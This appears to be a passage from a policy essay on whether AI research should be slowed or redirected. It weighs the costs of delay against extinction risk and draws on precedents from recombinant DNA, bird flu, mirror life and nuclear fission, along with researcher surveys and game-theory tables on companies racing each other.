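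In Bostrom's variations, giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the wait, while assuming that life after superintelligence will be much better shortens it. In the version he seems to find most realistic, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent after that. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending just as the rate drops to 5 percent. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early, for a similar reason.

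In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls arguing for acceleration in present circumstances "abhorrent". At 58 he would gain more from an early success than most younger people, but he worries about being killed before he turns 65. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that people want more than extra years for themselves. They want their children to be happy, for example, and the world not to end. The response was that this is true, but people also care about their parents, who have less time to wait.

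### Adopting a risky technology slowly

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, consider damage short of extinction, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may carry a hidden danger. If it does, disaster strikes at an unpredictable time, and some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the danger exists.

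Their example assumes a 20 percent chance that the new technology is dangerous and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years before disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of danger falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If a disaster happened, half of the industries using the technology could not stop using it, and would do damage worth between one and five times their output. The industries that could do the least damage should therefore adopt the new technology first, and the others should follow as confidence in its safety grows. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 percent and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 percent.

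Surprisingly, a more powerful technology should be introduced more slowly. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and if its benefits will keep growing for a very long time, missing the first few years sacrifices relatively little of the total. The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits this result to cases where the potential damage is large.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxing its use and temporarily banning it in the most dangerous industries. For research, as opposed to adoption, Gans recommends flexible rules, because the best approach depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefit.

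The model assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast however little they use the technology. If they can learn about it only by using the technology, 40 years without incident shouldn't reassure anyone when the technology was hardly used. The model also supports a cautious release more than a halt to research, and a cautious release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

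### A certain cost and a disputed risk

Someone can doubt that AI is dangerous and still have reason to accept a loss that is certain to reduce the risk, so disagreement among experts does not by itself rule out a delay. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a 90 percent chance that it would do nothing. The expected cut is 0.1 percentage points. That is enough to justify the delay if AI would have prevented a tenth of that year's deaths, but far too little if it would have prevented them all.

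The largest cost, losing the benefits of advanced AI, is about as uncertain as the danger. Jones observes that the two are linked, because the AI that could transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human survival. A system too weak to endanger anyone probably won't cure ageing. Critics who treat the lost cures as certain and the danger as science fiction therefore need a reason to expect AI that is brilliant at medicine but otherwise harmless. Specialized medical systems may fit that description, but even MIRI's draft treaty would allow them.

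Lost investment is much closer to certain but also smaller. If the whole $740 billion were lost and Americans alone bore it, each would lose about $2,200. If a life is valued at $10 million, $2,200 is a fair price for avoiding a 0.02 percent risk of death.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Expected-value reasoning can justify almost any restriction on research, however unlikely it is to help, if the stakes are large enough. Suppose ten quadrillion people might live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save ten million lives on average, which is more than the 6 million people who might die because of a year's delay.

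The same arithmetic can justify rejecting any restriction. If enforcing a ban raised the chance of a war that ended humanity by two in a billion, the ban would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate such risks to the nearest billionth, so the arithmetic gives no usable answer. Some philosophers would block the argument by treating probabilities below a certain limit as zero, but any particular limit is arbitrary, and many small risks that each fall below it can add up to a serious one.

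The usual case for redirecting AI research doesn't depend on numbers like these. A 10 percent chance of extinction is not tiny, and to be worthwhile for people now alive, a year's delay needs to cut the risk by somewhere between about 0.02 and 0.75 percentage points. When only present people count, some dangers don't justify the cost, as Jones found with a risk of 0.1 percent. The objection is stronger against someone who can justify a thirty-year halt only by appealing to quadrillions of future people. It also applies to a researcher who gives up a career for a tiny effect on the total risk.

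### Those who pay and those who gain

Adding up lives hides large differences between people. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in the next year. If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay improves that person's chance of survival as long as it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. For a patient with a 10 percent chance of dying within the year, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than about 10 points. A year's delay that cut the risk by 1 point would therefore improve the 20-year-old's chance of survival but reduce the patient's.

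Poorer people may also have reason to accept more risk. In Jones's simpler model, with *γ* at 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, the average American should not run the AI at all. By the same formula, someone who consumes half as much should run it for about five years, accepting roughly a 10 percent chance of extinction to raise their consumption to 86 percent of the American's present level. Most people are poorer than the average American, so a calculation based on American incomes may overstate how attractive caution is to them. This assumes the new wealth would reach the poor, which the model does not guarantee.

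Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to those who are worse off, it should launch superintelligence sooner, because old, sick and poor people have the least to lose and the least time to wait. He considers the opposite view, that society should wait longer because someone who has reached about 70 has already had a full life and the young deserve their turn. He rejects it because people may want to stop at 70 mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure.

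The owners of frontier AI companies, who now set the pace, have reason to move faster than most people would choose. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who value only their own survival should accept an even higher risk. The owners would also get far more than an average share of the profits while facing the same chance of death as everyone else.

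Governments could make a slowdown fairer by spending more on conventional medical research, exempting specialized medical AI, and paying researchers to retrain. These measures would not fully compensate a patient who dies waiting for a delayed treatment, but continuing without a slowdown risks killing everyone, including patients.

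## When other research communities changed course

The third premise of the argument for redirecting AI research is that researchers can keep to a new direction. If they can't, there is little use in working out how much sacrifice a change would justify. The best evidence comes from other sciences. Biologists have twice paused dangerous work, and most of those involved recently agreed never to create one kind of organism, but nuclear physicists went ahead and built the bomb.

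### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from one species to DNA from another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a tumour virus. A colleague worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use constantly and that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them in *E. coli*, but he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

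By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and Berg chaired the resulting committee. Its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* in July 1974. The eleven signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

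Many scientists protested against the moratorium, which lasted seven months, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and most of them agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for the vast majority of these projects, issued the rules in July 1976. Ordinary laboratory practice was enough for the safest experiments, while the most dangerous required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some work, researchers had to use *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

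Congress considered several bills but passed none. The NIH could still withhold funding from anyone who ignored the rules, and scientists were already used to its committees. This system worked well, though not perfectly. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The following year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing to clone the gene for insulin used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and started again.

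As experience suggested that the dangers were slight, the NIH relaxed its guidelines, beginning with a major revision that took effect in January 1979. Within a few years, most experiments needed little or no special review. In August 2026, the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines, after nearly 50 years, with a policy that would cover all biohazards but place fewer requirements on low-risk research.

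### Whether Asilomar succeeded

Berg later thought the early caution might have helped recombinant DNA succeed, since shared rules reassured the public and let the work go forward. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept a ban on their own research when they aren't sure they can contain a new threat.

*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) gives a much less flattering account of the Asilomar conference, in which biologists organized it because calls for public participation in genetic engineering had frightened them. "Self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar", according to one history quoted there, because scientists would have invited strict outside regulation if they had made no sacrifice. The organizers also kept the most controversial subjects off the agenda, including biological weapons and the genetic engineering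 of people. This let scientists treat a moral and political question as a technical one about laboratory safety, which they were the obvious people to answer.

Both accounts can be true. If fear of regulation made biologists careful, then a credible threat of regulation is useful to a government. But the critics are right that biologists made the decision themselves, and outsiders might have handled it well. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, suspended the riskier experiments. A panel of local residents studied the subject for months and recommended letting the work proceed with some extra precautions. The council followed that recommendation in February 1977.

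Leaving weapons off the agenda turned out to matter more. While Western biologists were agreeing on precautions, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to develop weapons with the new genetic techniques, and nothing decided in California restrained it.

Asilomar is also weak evidence about how scientists would behave if a danger turned out to be real. The moratorium lasted seven months, and researchers then learned that they had little to fear. Nobody knows how many would have kept to it if it had needed to last thirty years.

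### Bird flu

In 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives a virus or microbe new abilities. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to learn which mutations health authorities should look for in nature, but critics thought the experiments had made a pandemic more likely.

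A US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the details out of both papers. In January 2012, while people were still arguing about the request, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They later extended it to a year. Only the researchers' word held them to it, and the group was small enough for everyone to know everyone else. The board meanwhile changed its mind, and the papers came out in 2012. The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, although those who depended on US funding had to wait for new rules.

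The government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. Francis Collins, then the director of the NIH, said this halted 21 projects. Over the next three years the NIH exempted ten of them, five of which concerned MERS, a disease then killing people in the Middle East. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing such projects one at a time. Reviewers soon approved new work in both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories.

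Neither pause settled whether the experiments were worth the risk, and the Covid-19 pandemic reopened the argument because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research on any biological agent. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. A scientist who fails to recognize and report such work may lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

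So far the restrictions have held up some research that few people were worried about. The 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. It also reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would rather have seen money spent on safer facilities and training.

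MIRI's draft treaty would face the same problem, because officials would have to define the banned AI research narrowly enough to allow useful work, the AI equivalent of tuberculosis research. Biologists and their regulators have been trying to write such a definition for gain-of-function research since 2012.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would reverse both. Nobody has made any, but in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) think scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

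The US National Science Foundation held a workshop in 2018 where 80 or 90 synthetic-cell researchers discussed making a mirror cell. One participant recalls in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that "not one of us thought this was a bad idea". Six years later, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria. Some of them had hoped to create such bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that there was much danger.

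In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain why they changed their minds. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might enter the body through ordinary small injuries and multiply almost unopposed. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might leave it alone. It could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Engineers could make the bacterium depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, but someone else could then remove that safeguard fairly easily.

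They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins that could be used to assemble one. They proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs and which chemists can produce without bacteria. Most work on synthetic cells would also continue.

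The response was quick by the standards of science policy. Kate Adamala had already abandoned her own work towards a mirror cell (The Express Tribune, *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*), and she later said that virtually everyone in the small field had agreed not to build one (Slashdot, *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent mirror life (Noema, *The Doomsday Organism*). Several American funders confirmed that they would not pay for attempts to create it, and a UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium (The Biologist, *Danger in the mirror*). Germany's biosafety committee examined the warning and supported its main findings (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board urged governments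 to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could cross them (*Mirror Life*).

Governments have done less. The American policy of July 2026 covers mirror organisms in a six-word footnote, which counts creating them as dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy applies only to federally funded work, and according to its text, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. It does not generally prohibit designing organisms on a computer. Agencies have until January 2027 to write their detailed rules. Huxiu reported that, as of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by law.

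Support for a ban is also weaker outside the group that issued the warning. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes a survey of the kinds of professionals who would conduct or regulate such research. Only 27 percent wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, while 31 percent opposed a ban and 42 percent were unsure. But 80 percent thought governments should already be considering regulation, and nobody said that creating mirror life would carry no risk.

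The liveliest dispute is about where research should stop. Some biologists consider a broad moratorium on early-stage work premature and fear that it would deprive patients of useful medicines, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* in MIT Technology Review. Others reply that each new mirror component brings scientists closer to making a mirror organism.

Mirror life is the most encouraging of these cases for anyone who wants AI researchers to change course, because an argument persuaded people to give up an ambition they had held for years, before any accident had happened. But none of them could yet build a mirror cell, and their decision will be harder to keep to if building one becomes cheap enough for a single laboratory.

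### Nuclear fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. When chemists in Berlin discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split, he saw that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might build one. Early in 1939 he asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing results on fission. TIME's *Doomsday* treats his request as the only precedent for Berg's appeal, although Szilard wanted his colleagues to continue their research and only keep the results secret.

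In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to withhold their fission results from publication, but a single team's refusal was enough to defeat the effort. That April, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, the figure that determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. The same month, German physicists alerted their government to the possibility of nuclear explosives.

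Szilard had more success in 1940, after war had begun. He and Enrico Fermi had found that pure graphite would work well in a reactor, and he persuaded Fermi not to publish. By that summer American journals were voluntarily holding back papers on fission. German physicists tested graphite that contained impurities, concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes Arvin Quist as saying that the German programme might have been significantly different had they known the American results. But the secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

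Szilard also helped to start the American bomb project, by drafting the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project did so because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but work on the American bomb sped up. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left in December 1944, is the only scientist known to have quit the project on grounds of conscience. The others tested a bomb on 16 July 1945. The next day Szilard circulated the final version of a petition, and 70 scientists in Chicago signed it, asking the president to limit how the bomb was used against Japan but not to stop building it.

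By then the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, was under military command, and Japan was still fighting. Someone who had joined for one reason could easily find another reason to stay. Researchers who enter AI to make it safe and plan to leave if it becomes too dangerous should probably not rely on noticing when it does.

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the system of control was working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have drawn from this history, cites the argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise the same objection to a halt to AI research today, since American companies are ahead.

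### What the cases have in common with AI

The entries for AI in the last column describe frontier research, and several of the others are rough.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 | Mirror life, 2024 | Fission, 1939–45 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers able to do the work | Hundreds | Dozens | None yet, and few were trying | Dozens, then thousands | Thousands or tens of thousands |
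| Main source of money | Government | Government | Government and charities | Universities, then the military | Companies |
| Profit at stake | Little yet | Little | Little | Little | Enormous |
| How clear the danger was | Unknown | Clear if the virus escaped, but experts disputed how likely that was | Uncertain, though few specialists dismiss it | Certain, since a weapon was the aim | Disputed |
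| Safer substitute | Weakened bacteria | Partial, such as monitoring wild viruses | Mirror molecules made by chemists | None | Specialized AI, or designs that nobody has tested at scale |
| Military rivalry | Secret Soviet programme | Slight | Slight | Intense | Intense |

Clear evidence of danger seems to have mattered less than one would expect. Berg's committee had almost none and got its moratorium, whereas the physicists built the atomic bomb knowing what it was for. The biologists had little money at stake, had no open military rival, and could still do most of the research they wanted to do. Four cases are too few to separate these influences, since the favourable conditions nearly always occurred together.

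AI lacks most of those conditions. It has far more researchers, and companies now pay for the most advanced work. Those companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from it, whereas the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) said that the new techniques had "as yet" no practical application. A body like the NIH could stop a project by withholding a grant, but withholding grants would not stop a company with its own revenue.

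The 1974 letter was also narrower than the 2023 letter on pausing AI experiments. Berg's committee set no time limit, but it wanted to defer only two kinds of experiment, and some of its members would otherwise have been doing them. The organizers of the AI letter wanted every laboratory to stop training its most important product, and the companies' leaders had not agreed to stop. A narrower request from the heads of the frontier companies, addressed first to themselves, would be a closer parallel. Amodei's delay of Anthropic's next training run is a small step in that direction.

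According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), Katja Grace found in 2015 that the debates over AI and recombinant DNA both involved complicated reasoning about relatively novel risks from a new technology. In both debates, the warnings came largely from the people who knew the work best. With AI, as with mirror life, a mistake could be impossible to reverse, and a safeguard built into the first version can be missing from the next.

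Whether AI is closer to mirror life or to the bomb depends partly on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. No sane government wants a bacterium that would kill its own citizens and crops along with the enemy's, whereas a bomb's owner can choose where to drop it. Governments that believe they could control a superintelligence have the same reason to race as the physicists had in 1940, but an agreement not to build one becomes much easier to imagine if they come to believe that it would escape whoever built it. Shah made a similar point about companies when he said that an AI that wiped out humanity would kill its makers too. However, governments can't inspect the danger in advance, and the Soviet programme shows that some will take risks with things they can only partly control.

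### The cases people forget

These precedents may also be a biased sample. People remember Asilomar because scientists stopped some experiments. Hardly anyone would remember, fifty years later, an ignored appeal about a danger that never materialized.

The known cases may overstate how often scientists heed appeals to stop a line of research, because historians may be more likely to remember the appeals that succeeded. Suppose scientists have received 100 serious appeals, heeded 10 and ignored 90. If historians remember 8 of the 10 and only 6 of the 90, a reader will find that scientists stopped in 8 of 14 cases, or 57 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but nobody has a full list of appeals from which to calculate the real ones. The historical record also can't include a case in which scientists ignored a warning and the danger then killed everyone, because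 nobody would have survived to record it.

This is a good objection to using Asilomar to estimate how likely AI researchers are to stop. It is a weaker objection to Scher and colleagues, who cite the conference only to show that scientists can agree to a prohibition, since one example is enough to show that, however unusual it was.

Some of the bias also makes restraint look rarer than it is, because a scientist who thinks of a dangerous experiment and privately decides against it leaves no record. Berg postponed his work with tumour-virus genes after a conversation with a worried colleague, and people might never have heard about the delay if he had not later chaired the committee.

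## Whether AI researchers control the direction of their field

Paul Berg could postpone an experiment because he decided what his laboratory worked on. Most people who build frontier AI models lack that freedom because their employers own the chips and executives choose which models to train. The third premise of the argument for redirecting is that the AI research community can change its agenda, so the argument depends partly on how much of that agenda researchers control.

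### Who chooses the work

Companies built more than 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, and outsiders know less and less about how these models are built. According to United Nations University, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters or amount of data for several of their largest systems. A professor who wants companies to change how they train their models often can't find out what they currently do.

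Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, up from 40 percent in 2019. New researchers have also shifted toward companies. In 2011, about as many new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in universities as in companies. By 2022, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's index, 71 percent went to companies and 20 percent to universities.

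The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, convened a panel on the future of AI research. Its report, AAAI (2025), says that academics have a natural role in safety because they have no obligations to shareholders, but that they don't develop the leading models, which are too large and expensive. The panel asked whether partnerships with companies would help or create too great a conflict of interest. One professor who answered its survey complained that students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

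Universities still have some influence. In 2023, a Stanford team published direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train a model on human ratings, and several companies adopted it. But companies decide whether to use the methods that universities publish.

### What earns credit and money

Researchers need results that other people will notice, and benchmarks are an easy way to get them. If a new method raises the score on a well-known test from 71 to 76, a reviewer can see the gain in a minute and compare it with everyone else's. A researcher who has reduced the rate of a rare failure must first persuade the reviewer that the failure matters and that the test for it works. Capabilities research therefore has an advantage at conferences even when the reviewers care about safety.

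For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences to see how researchers justified their work. Performance was among the most common reasons. Only 15 percent of the papers explained how the work met a social need, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. The papers came from 2008–09 and 2018–19, before safety research had grown much, but a generation of students learned to imitate them.

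The field's history may also have discouraged safety research. AI went through several "winters", in which funding and interest collapsed after researchers promised too much. AAAI's panel thinks the community responded by avoiding speculation about the future and leaving the subject to philosophers such as Bostrom. A young computer scientist who wrote about machines taking control probably risked looking unserious.

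Companies pay safety researchers well too, so salaries alone don't explain the imbalance. Shares may matter more. In June 2026 Fudan University reported that Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. At that valuation, an employee who owns 0.001% of the company has $10 million of stock. If a long pause cut the share price by a fifth, that employee would lose $2 million, whether they worked on safety or capabilities.

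Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes it harder for the research community to choose its goals well. One of the six traps they describe is a "goal lottery", in which a goal spreads because of incentives or luck rather than merit. Another is an illusion of consensus, since researchers who use the same term may assume they want the same thing. Giving up AGI as a goal is good advice for people who can choose their goals, but a professor who stops talking about AGI has little effect on a company whose investors have paid for it.

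### What researchers say they want

Researchers might keep the field's present direction even if they controlled it. In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The 1,321 who estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8 to 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. About 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but respondents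 disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain they are. They sent their own survey to about 99,500 researchers who had recently published papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, while 10.6 percent named malicious use and 8.8 percent misinformation. About 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

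The two results can both be true, because someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance and considers a flood of fake news certain can reasonably name fake news as the bigger worry. The 3 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many researchers consider the danger real, but it suggests that few of them would give up much to avoid it. The survey was published in March 2026, but respondents answered it in June and July 2024.

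In the most direct survey question about redirecting the field, the AAAI panel asked 475 researchers about halting research aimed at AGI until there are methods for fully controlling such systems. Seven in ten opposed a halt, according to TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough*. But RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. Someone who thinks a halt is unenforceable may still agree that the danger is serious and reject only the third premise.

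The number may also be based on far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which themes to address. Only 31 percent of respondents, about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI.

In the same survey, 77 percent preferred to prioritize AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 percent preferred to pursue AGI directly. At face value, most of these researchers reject OpenAI's declared goal, which OpenAI pursues anyway. The choice was somewhat loaded, though, since few people would say they wanted an unacceptable balance. About three quarters also thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so many of them may have seen no need for a halt. By September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive were speaking openly of AGI's arrival.

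For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics, 16 percent from people in industry and 9 percent from safety researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists, and asked when people should build it, with options ranging from "never" to as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", but no other group came close to agreement, nor did the sample as a whole.

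Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43 percent thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have believed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. That position is sensible, but it gives little support to a campaign to stop any kind of AI research.

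Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent believed we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn such terms, and familiarity with another basic concept accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. Field also gave each participant one of four short passages, chosen at random. Reading about the danger hardly changed anyone's mind, which is evidence against the idea that ignorance explains the disagreement.

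Before the attack on Hugging Face, many AI researchers would have supported moving effort towards safety, and far fewer would have supported a halt. We can't tell from surveys taken then what researchers want now.

### Two companies and two sets of payoffs

Researchers who agreed on a new direction would still have to persuade employers that compete with one another. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In the table, the first number in each pair is what A gets and the second is what B gets. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

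| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by slowing down too, because 4 is more than 3. If B races, A does better by racing, because 2 is more than 0. The companies can therefore end up both slowing down or both racing, depending on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is the better choice for A only if *p* is more than two thirds.

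Now suppose that racing while the other company slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whether B races or slows down. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had slowed down.

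Verification solves the problem with the first set of payoffs. If inspectors can assure A that B has slowed down, *p* rises above two thirds and A slows down as well. With the second set, A would still race after the same assurance, because it could then get 5. Someone would also have to punish the company that races. A fine worth more than 1 makes the second situation like the first, and a fine worth more than 2 makes slowing down the best choice whatever the other company does. Imposing the fine fairly would still require inspectors to find out who raced.

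Verification can help even without fines if the companies face the choice repeatedly. Suppose there are ten rounds, and B starts racing as soon as it discovers that A has been racing in secret. A gets 40 if it cooperates throughout. If A cheats from the start and B discovers it after *k* rounds, A gets 5*k* + 2(10 − *k*), which is more than 40 only if *k* is at least seven. This reasoning fails if a short lead is enough to win permanently, as it might be with recursive self-improvement. It is also weaker in the last rounds, when a company caught cheating has little future cooperation to lose.

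The companies' public statements mostly fit the first table. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In June, Anthropic promised to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did so, which fits the table almost exactly. The company also planned to research the systems such a slowdown would need, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*.

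Companies can make such statements without acting on them, though, and some of their behaviour looks more like the second table. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, as Axios reported. Audits are a form of verification, so a company with the first set of payoffs ought to welcome them, unless it has some other objection to a particular bill. Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run while its rivals continued fits neither table, because slowing down alone brings the worst result in both. Anthropic probably accepted the six-week delay because it would set the company back far less than a real halt.

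The companies may also have different payoffs. If A has the first set and B the second, B will race, and A will race because it expects B to. One frontier company whose leader shared LeCun's lack of concern could keep all the others racing.

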